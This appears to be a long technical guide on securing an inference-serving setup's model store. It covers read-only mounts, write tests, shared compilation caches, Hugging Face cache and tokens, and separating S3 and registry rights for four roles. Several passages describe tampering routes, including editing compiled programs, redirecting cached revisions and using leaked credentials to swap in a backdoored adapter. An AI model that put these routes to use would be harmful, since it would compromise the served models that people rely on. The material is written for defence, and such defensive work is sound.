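| Design | Who writes the files | Disk space | Replicas that one altered copy can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init container with a volume per pod | Each pod's init container | 840 GB | One |
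| HyperPod node cache | The operator | 280 GB | Three |
| Shared file system | One publishing job | 140 GB | All six, plus any other service that loads the model |

If the chat server used the same model on the same machines, HyperPod would store another 280 GB because deployments don't share a cache directory, while the shared file system would need no extra space.

Local disks can also greatly shorten start-up time. Dong reports that caching Llama 3 70B locally cut start-up from 15–20 minutes to about one minute. Six replicas that start together need 14 minutes to read their combined 840 GB from a shared file system that delivers 1 GB per second in total.

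Servers don't need write access to a shared file system, but the volume usually has a read-write access mode because something has to write the models to it. KubeAI is another Kubernetes model-serving system. Its *Storage / Caching* documentation says that it supports ReadWriteMany file systems and that support for disks that many machines can only read is planned. An operator with a ReadWriteMany volume has to make each server's mount read-only.

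### A configuration for the four services

The company can now turn its four read-write mounts into one writable mount and three read-only ones. The first layer is on the NFS server, in the file `/etc/exports`. The publishing job runs on a machine of its own, with the address 10.0.5.10, and the servers run on machines whose addresses begin with 10.0.1:

```
/models  10.0.5.10(rw,root_squash)  10.0.1.0/24(ro,root_squash)
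```

An administrator then creates two persistent volumes for the same directory, one for publishing and one for serving. The serving volume looks like this:

```yaml
kind: PersistentVolume
metadata:
  name: models-read
spec:
  capacity: {storage: 2Ti}
  accessModes: [ReadOnlyMany]   # for matching only
  mountOptions: [ro]            # the machine mounts it read-only
  claimRef:                     # reserves it for the servers' claim
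    namespace: serving
    name: models-read
  nfs: {server: nfs.internal, path: /models}
```

The publishing volume has the access mode ReadWriteMany, no `ro` option, and a `claimRef` for a claim in a separate namespace, `publishing`. A namespace is a division of the cluster with its own permissions, and pods can use only claims from their own namespace. The `claimRef` keeps other claims from binding to the writable volume.

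The main settings for the contract-review server's pod are:

```yaml
spec:
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 2002             # this server's own account
    runAsGroup: 3000            # modelread
    supplementalGroups: [3001]  # contractread
  containers:
    - name: server
      securityContext:
        allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
        capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
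        readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      volumeMounts:
        - name: models
          mountPath: /models
          readOnly: true
          recursiveReadOnly: Enabled
        - name: scratch
          mountPath: /tmp       # writable, for this pod only
  volumes:
    - name: models
      persistentVolumeClaim:
        claimName: models-read
        readOnly: true          # covers every container in the pod
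    - name: scratch
      emptyDir: {}
```

The chat server runs as account 2001 and leaves out group 3001. The notebook server runs as account 2003 and keeps the group. The publishing job runs as account 2000 (`modelpub`), mounts the other claim without `readOnly`, and needs a rule that keeps it on its own machine. The cluster should keep all other pods off that machine because the file server accepts writes from it.

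Several of these settings overlap on purpose. If an engineer later removes `readOnly` from the pod to fix a start-up error, the machine's mount and the file server will still block writes. The company could also add a cluster rule that rejects any pod in the `serving` namespace with a writable mount of the store. Kyverno publishes a similar rule, but it covers only `hostPath` volumes, so the company would have to adapt it.

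### Testing from inside the serving container

A configuration file shows the intended access, which may differ from the actual access, so the company should test it by trying to write from inside the container. The test should use dummy files so that a successful deletion doesn't destroy a real model. The publisher creates a directory with a random name, such as `/models/write-test-8f31c2`, in a place where no server looks for models. The directory holds three small files, `a`, `b` and `c`, with the same owner, group and modes as the real model files.

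Some serving containers have no shell, but most have Python. The tester can run this script in the container with `kubectl exec`, which uses the server's own account:

```python
import os

d = "/models/write-test-8f31c2/"
attempts = {
    "create":    lambda: open(d + "new", "x"),
    "overwrite": lambda: open(d + "a", "w"),
    "rename":    lambda: os.rename(d + "b", d + "b2"),
    "delete":    lambda: os.remove(d + "c"),
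}
for name, attempt in attempts.items():
    try:
        attempt()
        print(name, "SUCCEEDED")
    except OSError as error:
        print(name, "failed:", error.strerror)

for folder, _, _ in os.walk("/"):
    if folder.endswith("write-test-8f31c2"):
        print("found at", folder)
```

All four attempts must fail, and the error message helps identify why. "Read-only file system" means that the mount refused the write. "Permission denied" suggests that the mount is writable and only file permissions blocked the change, so root could probably have made it. "No such file or directory" means that the test files are missing, so the test is inconclusive.

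To test the permissions without the read-only mount, the tester can run the first part of the script on the publishing machine under user ID 2002 and group ID 3000. The mount there is writable, so the permissions alone should make each attempt fail with "Permission denied".

The last three lines of the script look for a second route to the store. The random directory name should appear once, under `/models`. If it also appears under `/host/models` or `/scratch/shared`, the tester should repeat the four attempts there. The search skips directories that the server's account can't open, so the tester should also read `/proc/self/mountinfo`, which lists every mount in the container with its source and whether it is writable.

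The search can't reveal a control socket or a privileged container, so somebody has to read the pod's definition to find those. The other containers in the pod need their own tests, since each has its own mounts. The company can run the script automatically after each deployment and block the release if any attempt succeeds.

### Objections to read-only stores

The most immediate complaint about read-only mounts is that they break start-up downloads. Many servers fetch a missing model from the internet, and Intel's container starts a download when its cache is missing. When the download fails because the store is read-only, a new replica may fail too.

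That failure is useful for the contract-review server because, if someone misspells the model's name or a clean-up job deletes the model, the server stops instead of silently fetching one that no one at the company approved. However, the company must publish each model before starting a server that needs it. Dong's proposal discusses the same choice for a pod that lands on a machine without the model. Falling back to a download might prevent some failures, but Dong notes the long start-up time and writes that "we might prefer fail early". AWS chose the fallback for HyperPod, which is reasonable where an outage would do more harm than serving a model from the remote store, provided that the remote store is as well protected as the cache.

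Updates also need a separate job, so a data scientist who used to copy a new adapter into `/models` in a minute now has to submit it and wait. The delay will annoy people most in an emergency, when they are also most likely to ask for write access "just for today". But most emergencies involving a bad model don't require a new file. If the store still has version 6, an administrator can set the servers to load it instead of version 7 and restart them, without writing to the store. For urgent new models, the company can let a few people start the publishing job at any hour. This is a smaller concession than a writable mount because the job still checks and records what it publishes.

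The third problem is that some tools try to write files next to the model. Intel warns that downloads into an unwritable cache often fail on a lock file, a file that stops two programs from working on the same data at once. A server may also try to save compiled code or converted weights there. Engineers who see these errors may be tempted to make the whole store writable.

Giving the server the full path to a model directory often avoids the lock file, because the server has nothing to download. The server can write temporary files to a private directory elsewhere. OpenVINO combines a read-only container file system with a temporary one at `/tmp`, and Intel likewise requires a writable `/tmp` when the rest of the container is read-only. Compiled code that must survive a restart needs its own persistent cache outside the model store.

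### Starting from files the company trusts

A read-only mount protects whatever files are already in storage, including bad ones. If an attacker altered the contract adapter in March and the company switched to read-only mounts in April, the lawyers would go on using the altered adapter, and the mounts would protect it from accidental removal just as they protect the approved weights.

The company should therefore create an empty directory that only `modelpub` can write to, publish every model again from its original source or from a backup that the servers could not reach, and then point the servers at the new directory. This is safer than only changing the mounts on the old directory. The dates and owners in the old directory's listing are weak evidence that its files are unchanged, because anyone who could write to the store could often change those too. The company can keep the old directory,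 disconnected from every service, in case someone needs to check whether its files differed from the originals.

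## Caches that a serving process must write

The contract-review server can no longer write to `/models`, but it may still need to write elsewhere. Inference servers save files as they start, including some programs they run the next time they start. If the chat server can write to the same place, an attacker who controls the chat server can change what the contract-review server runs without touching `/models`.

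### Downloads, compiled programs and temporary files

A download cache holds model files that a server has fetched from the internet, so it doesn't have to fetch them again. A server that reads an approved model from `/models` doesn't need one.

A compilation cache holds programs generated from the model's structure. By default, vLLM uses PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, to turn a model's calculations into faster programs for a particular graphics processor. AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* explains that the compiler processes the model's operations, not its weights, so the compiled output for a 60 GB model is only about 15 MB.

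A temporary directory can hold compiled programs as well as data that a server needs only while it runs. According to PyTorch's *Engine Caching*, one PyTorch add-on keeps compiled programs under `/tmp` by default. Two containers that mount the host's `/tmp` could therefore share both kinds of file.

| Cache | Default location | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | `~/.cache/huggingface/hub` | Weights, configuration, tokenizer and other model files |
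| vLLM | `~/.cache/vllm` | Compiled programs, tuning settings and downloaded assets such as tokenizer files |
| Triton compiler | Inside vLLM's cache, or `~/.triton/cache` if compile caching is off | Programs for graphics processors |
| PyTorch's TensorRT add-on | `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache` | Compiled programs |
| OpenVINO Model Server | `/opt/cache` | Compiled models or programs for graphics processors |

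The Triton compiler in the third row is unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton server. Because the compiler's cache has a fallback location, an operator who turns off vLLM's compile cache may still have a writable cache to protect.

### How a shared compilation cache reopens the path

vLLM assumes that its cache directories are private and trusted. It loads their contents without cryptographic integrity checks, and some of the formats can execute code. Anyone who can write there may be able to crash the server or run code on it, so vLLM advises operators to protect the cache as carefully as the vLLM installation itself.

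Suppose the chat and contract-review servers run on one machine and share a compilation cache. If an attacker on the chat server edits a program in the cache, the contract-review server will run the edited program with its own rights the next time it starts. The files in `/models` would not change, just as they don't when a model is uploaded through a load call. An altered program for the graphics processor could also change the model's answers without changing the weights.

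Operators can create this arrangement by following performance advice. Govedič, Zou and colleagues recommend generating the cache once and sharing it among instances in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*. That is safe if a trusted job generates the cache and the servers can't change it. But AWS's example mounts a host directory in the serving pod without making it read-only. If two services on one machine use that example unchanged, each can write programs that the other runs.

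AWS also suggests uploading the cache to a storage bucket and copying it to new machines. It tells operators to label each cache with the model, the number of processors that share it, the processor type and the PyTorch version. These labels prevent a server from loading incompatible programs, but they don't identify who wrote the programs. A program altered on one machine could spread to every new machine that uses a cache with the same labels.

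The example's use of `XDG_CACHE_HOME`, a general setting for where programs keep their caches, causes a less obvious problem. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, this setting also moves Hugging Face's directory unless the operator has set `HF_HOME`. A server that downloaded models from Hugging Face would then store those models and any saved access token in the directory intended for compiled programs.

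### OpenVINO Model Server

Intel's OpenVINO Model Server has an optional cache for compiled models, which the server must be able to read and write. The example in OpenVINO's *Model Cache* mounts the model read-only and the cache read-write. The server still needs the original model files when it uses the cache, but their presence doesn't prove that the cached version is genuine. If another service can write to the cache, mounting the model read-only gives incomplete protection.

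In logs from November 2021, a small face-detection model took about 3.5 seconds to load on a GPU the first time and about 0.4 seconds the second time. According to OpenVINO, caching may bring no benefit on a CPU and can even slow loading. An operator who measures no improvement can leave the cache off and remove the writable mount.

The cache can also expose a model's contents. Some operators encrypt their models and decrypt them with a custom loader, and an unencrypted cache would defeat that precaution. OpenVINO therefore never caches models that come through a custom loader.

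### How Hugging Face's download cache finds a file

Many programs, including vLLM, use Hugging Face's library to download models. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes its layout. Each model has its own folder with three main subdirectories:

- `blobs` holds the actual files, each named after a hash.
- `snapshots` has a folder for each revision, with ordinary file names that link to the blobs.
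- `refs` translates names such as `main` into the identifier of a revision.

To find a cached file under `main`, the library reads the identifier in `refs/main`, opens the matching snapshot folder and follows the link to a blob. Someone with write access can redirect the lookup by changing that identifier. They can also edit a blob without renaming it, because the library doesn't recalculate the hash during lookup.

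Two revisions that contain an identical file link to the same blob. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* gives an example in which revisions of 1.5 and 1.4 GB take up only 1.9 GB together. However, an altered blob affects every revision that links to it, so going back to last month's revision may load the same altered file. The library also never deletes old revisions automatically, so a cache keeps growing until somebody clears it.

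### Why a complete cache can fail on a read-only file system

The library keeps its lock files in a separate `.locks` directory and may try to write there even when it has nothing to download. In *Cannot use Hugging Face cache on a read-only filesystem*, a Hugging Face forum user reports crashes even though the weights were already complete on a read-only disk. An error trace in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Module 3 Error on import flask_app*, a post on a course forum, suggests that this happens because the library creates the lock's directory before it checks whether the file is in the cache.

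A read-only cache can also cause a program to use an outdated file without warning. Hugging Face's *Fix cached_files silently returning stale file on read-only filesystem (EROFS)* describes this problem in Transformers, the company's library for running models. The library found a newer revision online, failed to write it to the cache and returned the old file without an error. After the fix, the library reports the failure, and the calling program can retry the download in a temporary directory. For the contract-review server, the old behaviour happened to be safer, because the old file was the approved one and a retry could fetch a revision that nobody had reviewed.

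The company can avoid the problem by downloading the model beforehand and setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`. The library then uses only cached files, without contacting Hugging Face's site, and reports an error if a file is missing. An offline server should not need to create a download lock, but the operator should test this with the installed version of the library. If the server specifies the full revision identifier instead of `main`, the library also doesn't need to read `refs/main`. An offline server relies entirely on its cache, so its safety depends on the cache's permissions.

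If the publishing job instead copies a model from this cache into `/models`, it has to follow the links, as `cp -rL` does. Otherwise, the copied snapshot folder would contain links to blobs that don't exist in the new location.

### Access tokens in a personal cache

Developers often mount their own `~/.cache/huggingface` in a container to reuse models they have downloaded. Intel warns that this also mounts the access token saved when the developer logged in to Hugging Face. The container can then act as the developer, even though nobody passed it a token. A model that requires permission may therefore work on the developer's machine and fail elsewhere.

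A read-only mount doesn't protect the developer's token, because an attacker only needs to read it. Hugging Face's library also uses tokens for calls that change a repository, such as creating a commit. If the developer's token allows such changes, a server that has it can publish a new version online even if the server can't write to any shared model directory.

Intel's instructions for reusing a personal cache include a command that gives the group read and write access to everything in the directory, including the token file. On shared machines, Intel recommends mounting a dedicated cache directory and supplying the token as a secret. Mounting only the `hub` subdirectory also excludes a token saved in the default location. If the company finds that a server had access to someone's token, it should revoke the token as well as remove the mount.

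The same confusion can arise with a shared cache. CAIS's *How to use the global Hugging Face model cache* describes one that a research cluster's administrators maintain. Users can reach it by passing the `cache_dir` argument or setting `HF_HOME`. Passing the argument is safer because `HF_HOME` also determines where a login saves its token. On a cluster where users can write to the shared directory, a login could save a token where others might read it.

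### Private, prebuilt and shared caches

A private cache belongs to one serving process. Its main drawback is that a new pod starts with an empty cache and must repeat work. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured this in vLLM 0.10.1.1 on an H100 graphics processor. Producing and storing the compiled programs took 11 to 21 seconds, depending on the model, while loading them from a cache took 3 to 6 seconds. AWS reports larger savings for larger models, with times falling from about 53 to 6 seconds at 60 GB and from about 80 to 6 seconds at 640 GB.

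With a prebuilt cache, a trusted job compiles the model once, and servers load the result from a read-only mount. Each combination of model, processor type, number of processors and software version needs its own build. In AWS's test with a 67 GB model, supplying the cache in advance cut the first pod's start-up on a new machine from 65 to 16 seconds.

A shared writable cache needs no build job, because the first server to start fills it for the others. It can have practical problems as well as security ones. For example, MIT SuperCloud's *File Locking* reports that the cluster's network file system doesn't support file locks, and suggests a local disk for programs that need them.

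The following table applies AWS's times for a 140 GB model to the company's six contract-review replicas on two machines. It assumes that the compiled programs take up 15 MB, as they do for AWS's 60 GB model.

| Arrangement | Compilation step at start-up | Disk for compiled programs | Who can change a replica's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private to each replica | About 60 seconds for each new pod | 90 MB | That replica |
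| Prebuilt, one read-only copy | About 6 seconds | 15 MB | The trusted jobs |
| Shared and writable, one per machine | About 60 seconds for the first pod, then 6 | 30 MB | Every service with the mount |

Private copies of the weights would take 840 GB, so it makes sense to share one read-only copy. Compiled programs are tiny, and giving each replica a private copy adds about a minute to its start-up. If the company replaces the six replicas one at a time, the update takes about five and a half minutes longer with private caches than with a prebuilt cache.

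Private caches become impractical when compilation takes much longer. PyTorch's *Reducing Compile Time* (2026) gives a range of tens of minutes to a few hours for very large models. Operators can turn compilation off with vLLM's `--enforce-eager` option, which shortens start-up but loses compilation's throughput gain on every request. AWS puts that gain at 5–30%.

### Caches for the four services

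The contract-review server can use a private cache that starts empty. A new replica can already take minutes to read its weights, and the lawyers can probably tolerate one more. The operator adds these settings to the pod from the previous example:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
    - name: server
      env:
        - {name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE, value: "1"}
        - {name: HF_HOME, value: /cache/huggingface}
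        - {name: VLLM_CACHE_ROOT, value: /cache/vllm}
      volumeMounts:
        - {name: cache, mountPath: /cache}
  volumes:
    - name: cache
      emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 5Gi}
```

An `emptyDir` survives a container crash, so an attacker who controlled the server could leave a program there that runs when the container restarts. After a suspected break-in, the company should therefore delete the pod and its cache, not just restart the container.

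The chat server has more reason to use a prebuilt cache because it may need new replicas quickly when traffic rises. The company can prepare one as follows:

1. A build job loads the approved model with an empty cache, using the same software and type of processor as the chat server. It accepts no outside requests and has no write access to `/models`.
2. The publishing job copies the compiled programs into a new versioned directory under `/models`.
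3. An init container in each chat pod copies that directory into the pod's private cache.
4. The server starts with the copy and compiles anything that is missing.

Copying 15 MB takes little time and avoids errors if vLLM tries to write to its cache. Mounting the programs directly as read-only would protect them better, but the company would first have to check that vLLM starts that way. AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, divides the work similarly. Servers fetch compiled programs from a remote store, and a separate `save_cache()` call adds new ones, so a company could give only the build job permission to write to that store.

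The notebook server needs a download cache because data scientists try out models that nobody has approved yet. The cache should have its own volume. No other service should mount that volume, and the build job should not take anything from it. If a data scientist wants to put a model into service, the publishing job should fetch it again from the original source instead of copying it from the notebook cache.

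To test the separation, the company can create a file with a random name in each service's cache and search for it from every other container. It should also search each serving container for Hugging Face token files, including directories mounted read-only.

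## Separate rights to publish and to read in buckets and registries

Suppose the company outgrows its file server and moves the contents of `/models` to a bucket on Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. Programs now reach the files over the network, and the credential each program presents determines what S3 lets it do. Some tools let an operator mount a bucket as a read-only directory, but this restricts only requests that go through the mount. If the contract-review server also holds a key that can write to the bucket, an attacker who controls the server can use the key to upload files directly. Model registries, which are catalogues of models and their versions, work in much the same way, attaching rights to accounts and access tokens.

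Old keys can also remain in use after a configuration change. Programs built with AWS's software libraries look for credentials in a fixed series of places and use the first valid ones they find. According to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*, a program that finds credentials early in the series keeps using them even after an operator gives its pod a new role. An engineer could attach a read-only role to the chat server, and the server could still write because an old read-write key was in its environment variables.

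### What the trainer, approver, publisher and server need

A company can divide the work among four roles. A trainer makes a model and submits it. An approver examines the submission and decides whether the company should use it. The publisher, which here is still the publishing job, copies approved models to the place where servers look for them. A server can only read models from that place.

The company gives each role its own credential and creates three buckets: `models-staging` for submissions, `models-approvals` for the approver's decisions and `models-prod` for models in service. In S3's own permission names, the roles need the following:

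| Role | `models-staging` | `models-approvals` | `models-prod` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | `s3:PutObject` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Approver | `s3:ListBucketVersions`, `s3:GetObjectVersion` | `s3:PutObject` | Nothing |
| Publisher | `s3:GetObjectVersion` | `s3:GetObject` | `s3:ListBucket`, `s3:GetObject`, `s3:PutObject` |
| Server | Nothing | Nothing | `s3:ListBucket`, `s3:GetObject` |

S3 refuses any request that no policy allows, so "Nothing" needs no rule. The publisher has the longest policy:

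```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {"Effect": "Allow",
     "Action": "s3:GetObjectVersion",
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::models-staging/*"},
    {"Effect": "Allow",
     "Action": "s3:GetObject",
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::models-approvals/*"},
    {"Effect": "Allow",
     "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::models-prod"},
    {"Effect": "Allow",
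     "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::models-prod/*"}
  ]
}
```

A server's policy keeps only the last two statements, without `s3:PutObject`. The company can narrow it further, for example by keeping the chat server out of the folder that holds the contract adapter.

`s3:PutObject` allows replacing files as well as creating them, because S3 has no separate permission for overwriting. A faulty publishing job could therefore overwrite a release that is already in service. The job can prevent this by including the header `If-None-Match: *` when it writes a release, which makes S3 reject the write if the name already exists.

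None of the four roles can delete files or change permissions. Anyone who can edit a bucket's policy (`s3:PutBucketPolicy`) or an account's permissions (`iam:PutRolePolicy`) can grant themselves everything else, so they belong in *W(a)* too.

Ready-made policies are usually broader than this. In a guide to running KServe on its cloud, AWS gives the serving account the `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess` policy. This prevents the server from changing any model but lets it read every bucket in the company's AWS account. If the company also kept its agreements in S3, an attacker who took over the public chat server could download them.

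### From submission to service

A new contract adapter goes through these steps:

1. The trainer uploads it to `models-staging/contracts/candidate-83/`. The bucket has versioning turned on, so S3 gives every upload of a file its own version ID.
2. A test job loads the candidate and runs the behavioural tests. Its credential can only read `models-staging`, since the candidate might contain code.
3. The approver reviews the results and writes a record to `models-approvals`. The record lists each file with the version ID that the test job used.
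4. The publishing job copies exactly those versions to `models-prod/contracts/8/`, a folder that no earlier release has used.
5. The job checks that every file has arrived and matches the approved one, for example by comparing digests.
6. The job changes the pointer, a small file called `models-prod/pointers/contracts`, from `contracts/7` to `contracts/8`.
7. An operator restarts one replica, checks its answers and then restarts the rest.

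The version IDs matter because the trainer can still write to the staging bucket after the test. Suppose the test job reads the adapter at 10:00, the trainer uploads a different file under the same name at 10:05, and the publishing job copies the adapter at 10:10. If the approval named only the folder, the company would publish the untested file.

Separating the rights also makes it less likely that stolen credentials will let an attacker change a served model. Suppose again that each role has a 2% yearly chance of compromise, independent of the others. If the trainer, approver and publisher could all write to `models-prod`, the chance that an attacker could change a served model would be 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%. With separate rights, the attacker needs either the publisher's credential or both the trainer's and the approver's, and the chance falls to about 2.04%. These figures count only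 changes that avoid an honest review. An attacker with only the trainer's credential can still submit a backdoored adapter and hope that the tests miss it.

The gain disappears if one person holds both the trainer's and the approver's credentials. A small team may have too few people to separate all four roles, but it can at least require someone other than the trainer to approve each release.

### Tags, aliases and deployment specifications

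Even if nobody can alter the files in `contracts/6`, `contracts/7` and `contracts/8`, someone who can edit the pointer can still decide which version the lawyers use. They could return the server to version 6, which the company withdrew because it misread termination clauses, or point it at a different model. Permission to edit the pointer is therefore write access. The same is true of permission to edit a registry tag or alias such as `production`, or a deployment specification, the file that tells a cluster which model to run.

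Someone who can edit the Kubernetes objects that NVIDIA's Dynamo follows can likewise change which adapter it loads, without write access to the bucket.

They can choose only files that the server can read. If the contract-review server can read only `models-prod`, they are limited to published models. If it has `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess`, they could also choose an unapproved candidate from `models-staging`, or a file in their own AWS account that they had opened to the server. Narrow read permissions therefore help protect integrity as well as confidentiality.

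*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for how firmly a reference identifies a file. A moving reference such as a `latest` alias scores 0, and a name whose contents can change without review scores 1. A pinned version scores 2, or 3 if signatures or enforced policies also support it. Brandes, an independent researcher, argues that this score should be at least as high as the power the artefact receives, which is rated 3, the maximum, for anything that can affect how a production model behaves. By that standard, writing "version 8" in the contract-review server's settings is not enough unless the company also controls who can edit those settings.

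Pointers also make it harder to find out later which model gave an answer. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a record-keeping system for a large training project. In this system, a served model's name and network address identify only the entry point, because different versions can be served under the same name. A manifest (a file listing a release's details) in the weights' directory identifies the model. When a server starts, the launch procedure writes a second manifest that links those weights to the network address, and copies it to a central registry.

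With such records, the company could identify which replicas had loaded an altered adapter. But the project built them to trace test scores back to the right weights, and they need more protection to be useful against an attacker. Anyone who can write to the weights' directory can also edit the manifest beside them, so the central copies need separate permissions.

### Object versioning and retention locks

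When someone overwrites a file in a bucket with versioning, S3 keeps the old version and makes the new one current. An ordinary deletion only adds a delete marker, which hides the file. To destroy an old version, a person must name its version ID and hold the permission `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`.

A retention lock prevents even that until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, which differ in what an administrator can override:

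| Action | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a locked version or shorten its lock | Anyone with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` | Nobody, including the account's root user |
| Upload a new version under the same name | Anyone with `s3:PutObject` | Anyone with `s3:PutObject` |
| Hide the file behind a delete marker | Anyone with `s3:DeleteObject` | Anyone with `s3:DeleteObject` |
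| Send servers to a different model | Anyone who controls the pointer | Anyone who controls the pointer |

The last three rows show that a lock preserves the approved copy but doesn't make servers use it. An attacker with `s3:PutObject` could upload altered weights under a locked file's name, and a server that requested the file by name would get the altered version. The lock would let the company recover the original, but to keep servers from loading the altered version, the company has to restrict `s3:PutObject` or have servers request files by version ID, which means also granting them `s3:GetObjectVersion`.

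Governance mode is easy to override by accident. The override requires a special permission and an extra request header, but the S3 web console adds that header by default. An administrator with the permission can therefore delete a locked version in the console without any extra step. In compliance mode, the only way to remove a version before its retention period ends is to delete the AWS account.

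The company can set a default lock on the bucket, which S3 applies to each new file. The publishing job then doesn't need `s3:PutObjectRetention` and is safer without it. A lock on an individual file overrides the default, so a compromised job with that permission could upload files with a one-day lock instead of the usual 90 days. It could also extend the locks on files that the company wanted to delete. If the job must set its own locks, a condition in the bucket's policy can set minimum and maximum lock periods.

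In compliance mode, the company also can't delete a faulty release until the lock expires. If it discovers that version 7 contains confidential text from an agreement, it can only stop using the model. Locked releases also take up storage. With a new 140 GB release every month and a one-year lock, the bucket holds about 1.7 TB that nobody can delete.

It is hard to choose a fixed end date for a lock because nobody knows in advance how long a release will stay in service. S3 also offers an event hold, which keeps a file locked until someone releases the hold and then for a further set period. The company could release the hold when it retires a model and keep the files for another 30 days in case it needs them again. A legal hold also has no end date, but anyone with `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` can remove it, and no waiting period follows.

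Other storage services with an S3-style interface may not offer these protections. Hugging Face's interface supports neither object versioning nor bucket policies. It accepts related settings in requests but ignores them, so a script that relied on such a setting could finish without an error and leave the files unprotected.

### Credentials inside one pod

An init container can have a writable mount while the server in the same pod has a read-only one. Their bucket credentials are harder to separate because both containers share the pod's service account, which Kubernetes uses to identify programs. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that an operator chooses this account in the `serviceAccountName` field of the pod's specification. Kubernetes then gives the account's credentials to the pod.

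Cloud providers attach bucket rights to a pod's service account. AWS (2025) links each service account to a single IAM role, an AWS identity with its own permissions, and makes the role's credentials available to the pod's containers. According to AWS's *EKS Pod Identity Associations*, linking a second role to the same account fails with an error. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* gives the example of granting all pods that use a particular service account read access to a bucket. If an init container can write to a bucket through this kind of role, the server normally can too, even after the init container has finished.

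The operator can get around this in two ways. One is to store an access key in a Kubernetes Secret and give it only to the init container, as Intel does with its Hugging Face token, but someone then has to replace the key regularly. The other is to name the server in the `skip-containers` annotation, which is part of AWS's older method of linking roles to service accounts. Containers named there don't receive the role's token, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS Pod Identity Webhook* (2025), but a misspelt name or a later edit to the pod would give the server the token.

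Often neither is necessary. An init container that only downloads from `models-prod` needs the same rights as a server that reads the bucket itself, so the two can share a read-only role without harming integrity. A separate job with its own service account is better when the download needs rights that the server should not have, for example when the job also converts a model and uploads the result, or reads submissions from `models-staging`.

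The separation then depends on who can use the job's service account. Datadog Security Labs shows that any pod running under a linked service account receives that account's AWS access. Anyone who can create pods in the `publishing` namespace could therefore start one that acts as the publisher. The company should also avoid giving bucket rights to a namespace's `default` account, because Kubernetes assigns it to every pod that doesn't specify another.

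A shared name can extend those rights to other clusters. In a Google Cloud fleet, a group of clusters managed together, accounts with the same name and namespace count as one identity, according to Google Cloud's *About fleet Workload Identity Federation*. Suppose a data scientist runs a test cluster in the company's fleet and creates an account called `modelpub` in a namespace called `publishing`. If the company had granted the publisher's rights through the fleet's shared identity, pods in the test cluster could use them.

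AWS warns that a container can obtain its machine's role, and may be able to obtain the roles of other pods on that machine, unless an operator blocks access to the metadata service that supplies each machine's credentials. This is another reason to run the publishing job on its own machine.

### Coffea-Casa's upload credentials

Coffea-Casa, a facility where physicists analyse particle-collision data, uses a much simpler arrangement. Its Triton server, which has two GPUs, loads models from an S3-compatible bucket. Each user's session has environment variables containing the bucket's name, address and credentials. The facility's instructions include a short Python function that uploads a whole model directory.

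This is convenient because a physicist who has just trained a model can upload it from the same notebook and use it in an analysis without writing to an administrator or waiting for a review. Researchers may train many versions in a week, and most don't merit the time an approval would take.

In return, the facility trusts its users and the code they run. Any Python package a user installs can read the session's environment variables and use the credentials in them. The sample code puts the model in a folder named after the model, but the user chooses that name, so only the credential's permissions could keep one user out of another's folder. If all sessions had the same key to the whole bucket, then under the least-trusted-writer rule every model would be only as trusted as the least trusted session. That may be acceptable among colleagues who run only their own analyses, but not for the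 contract-review server, whose users can't judge the people who supply its model.

The University of Chicago runs a similar service for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, but its administrators activate the models. According to US ATLAS's *Triton Inference Server (UChicago)*, users request S3 credentials, upload models to a folder named after their account, and then ask the administrators to activate each one. The administrators can therefore review a model before it runs. But the server also checks the repository every 60 seconds, so if a user can still write to the folder after activation, the server could start using a changed model about a minute later without another review. Copying activated models to a bucket that users can't write to would prevent this.

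### Folders for each team or separate stores

The smallest improvement on a shared key is to give each user or team a credential that can write only to their own folder. For a user called Alice, the S3 policy would allow `s3:PutObject` on `arn:aws:s3:::triton-models/alice/*`. The slash before the asterisk is needed because `alice*` would also match a folder called `alice-and-bob`.

A large operator may not want a separate IAM role for every team. HackerNoon gives the example of a platform with 500 customers, whose roles for S3 alone would use up half of an AWS account's role quota. AWS's newer method can label each pod's session with its namespace, so one shared role can let each team write only to the folder named after its namespace. The operator could also narrow a particular pod's rights with a session policy, but AWS requires the labels to be turned off when using one.

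Temporary credentials reduce the harm from a stolen key. Apache Polaris' *Configuring S3 Storage* describes how a data catalogue gives its clients short-lived credentials with limited scope instead of a permanent key. A model registry could do the same for uploads. A stolen credential would soon expire, but any file the thief had already uploaded would remain.

| Arrangement | Who can change Alice's model | Wait before a new model runs | What teams still share |
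|---|---|---|---|
| One key for every session | Every user | Upload only | Bucket and server |
| A folder for each user | Alice | Upload only | Bucket and server |
| Staging, approval and publishing | The publishing job | Upload and review | Bucket and server |
| A bucket and server for each team | Alice's team | Upload only | Little except the cluster |

Folders keep users from overwriting one another's files, but the same server still loads all the models. If the server has Triton's Python backend, code in one team's model could interfere with another team's model in memory. Only separate servers prevent that, and they are expensive. With two GPUs, Coffea-Casa could give at most two teams their own GPU. A facility could instead run one server for experiments and another for models that have passed review.

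### Testing the credentials

The tester should first check which identity each container actually has. On AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` prints it. If the server's container has the publisher's role, the separation has failed, even if the pod's specification looks correct.

Next, the tester tries operations that each role should be denied. From the server, these include uploading an empty file with a random name to `models-prod` and reading a dummy submission in `models-staging`. From the trainer's account, the tester tries to write an approval and to change a pointer made for the test. S3 should return "Access Denied" for every attempt.

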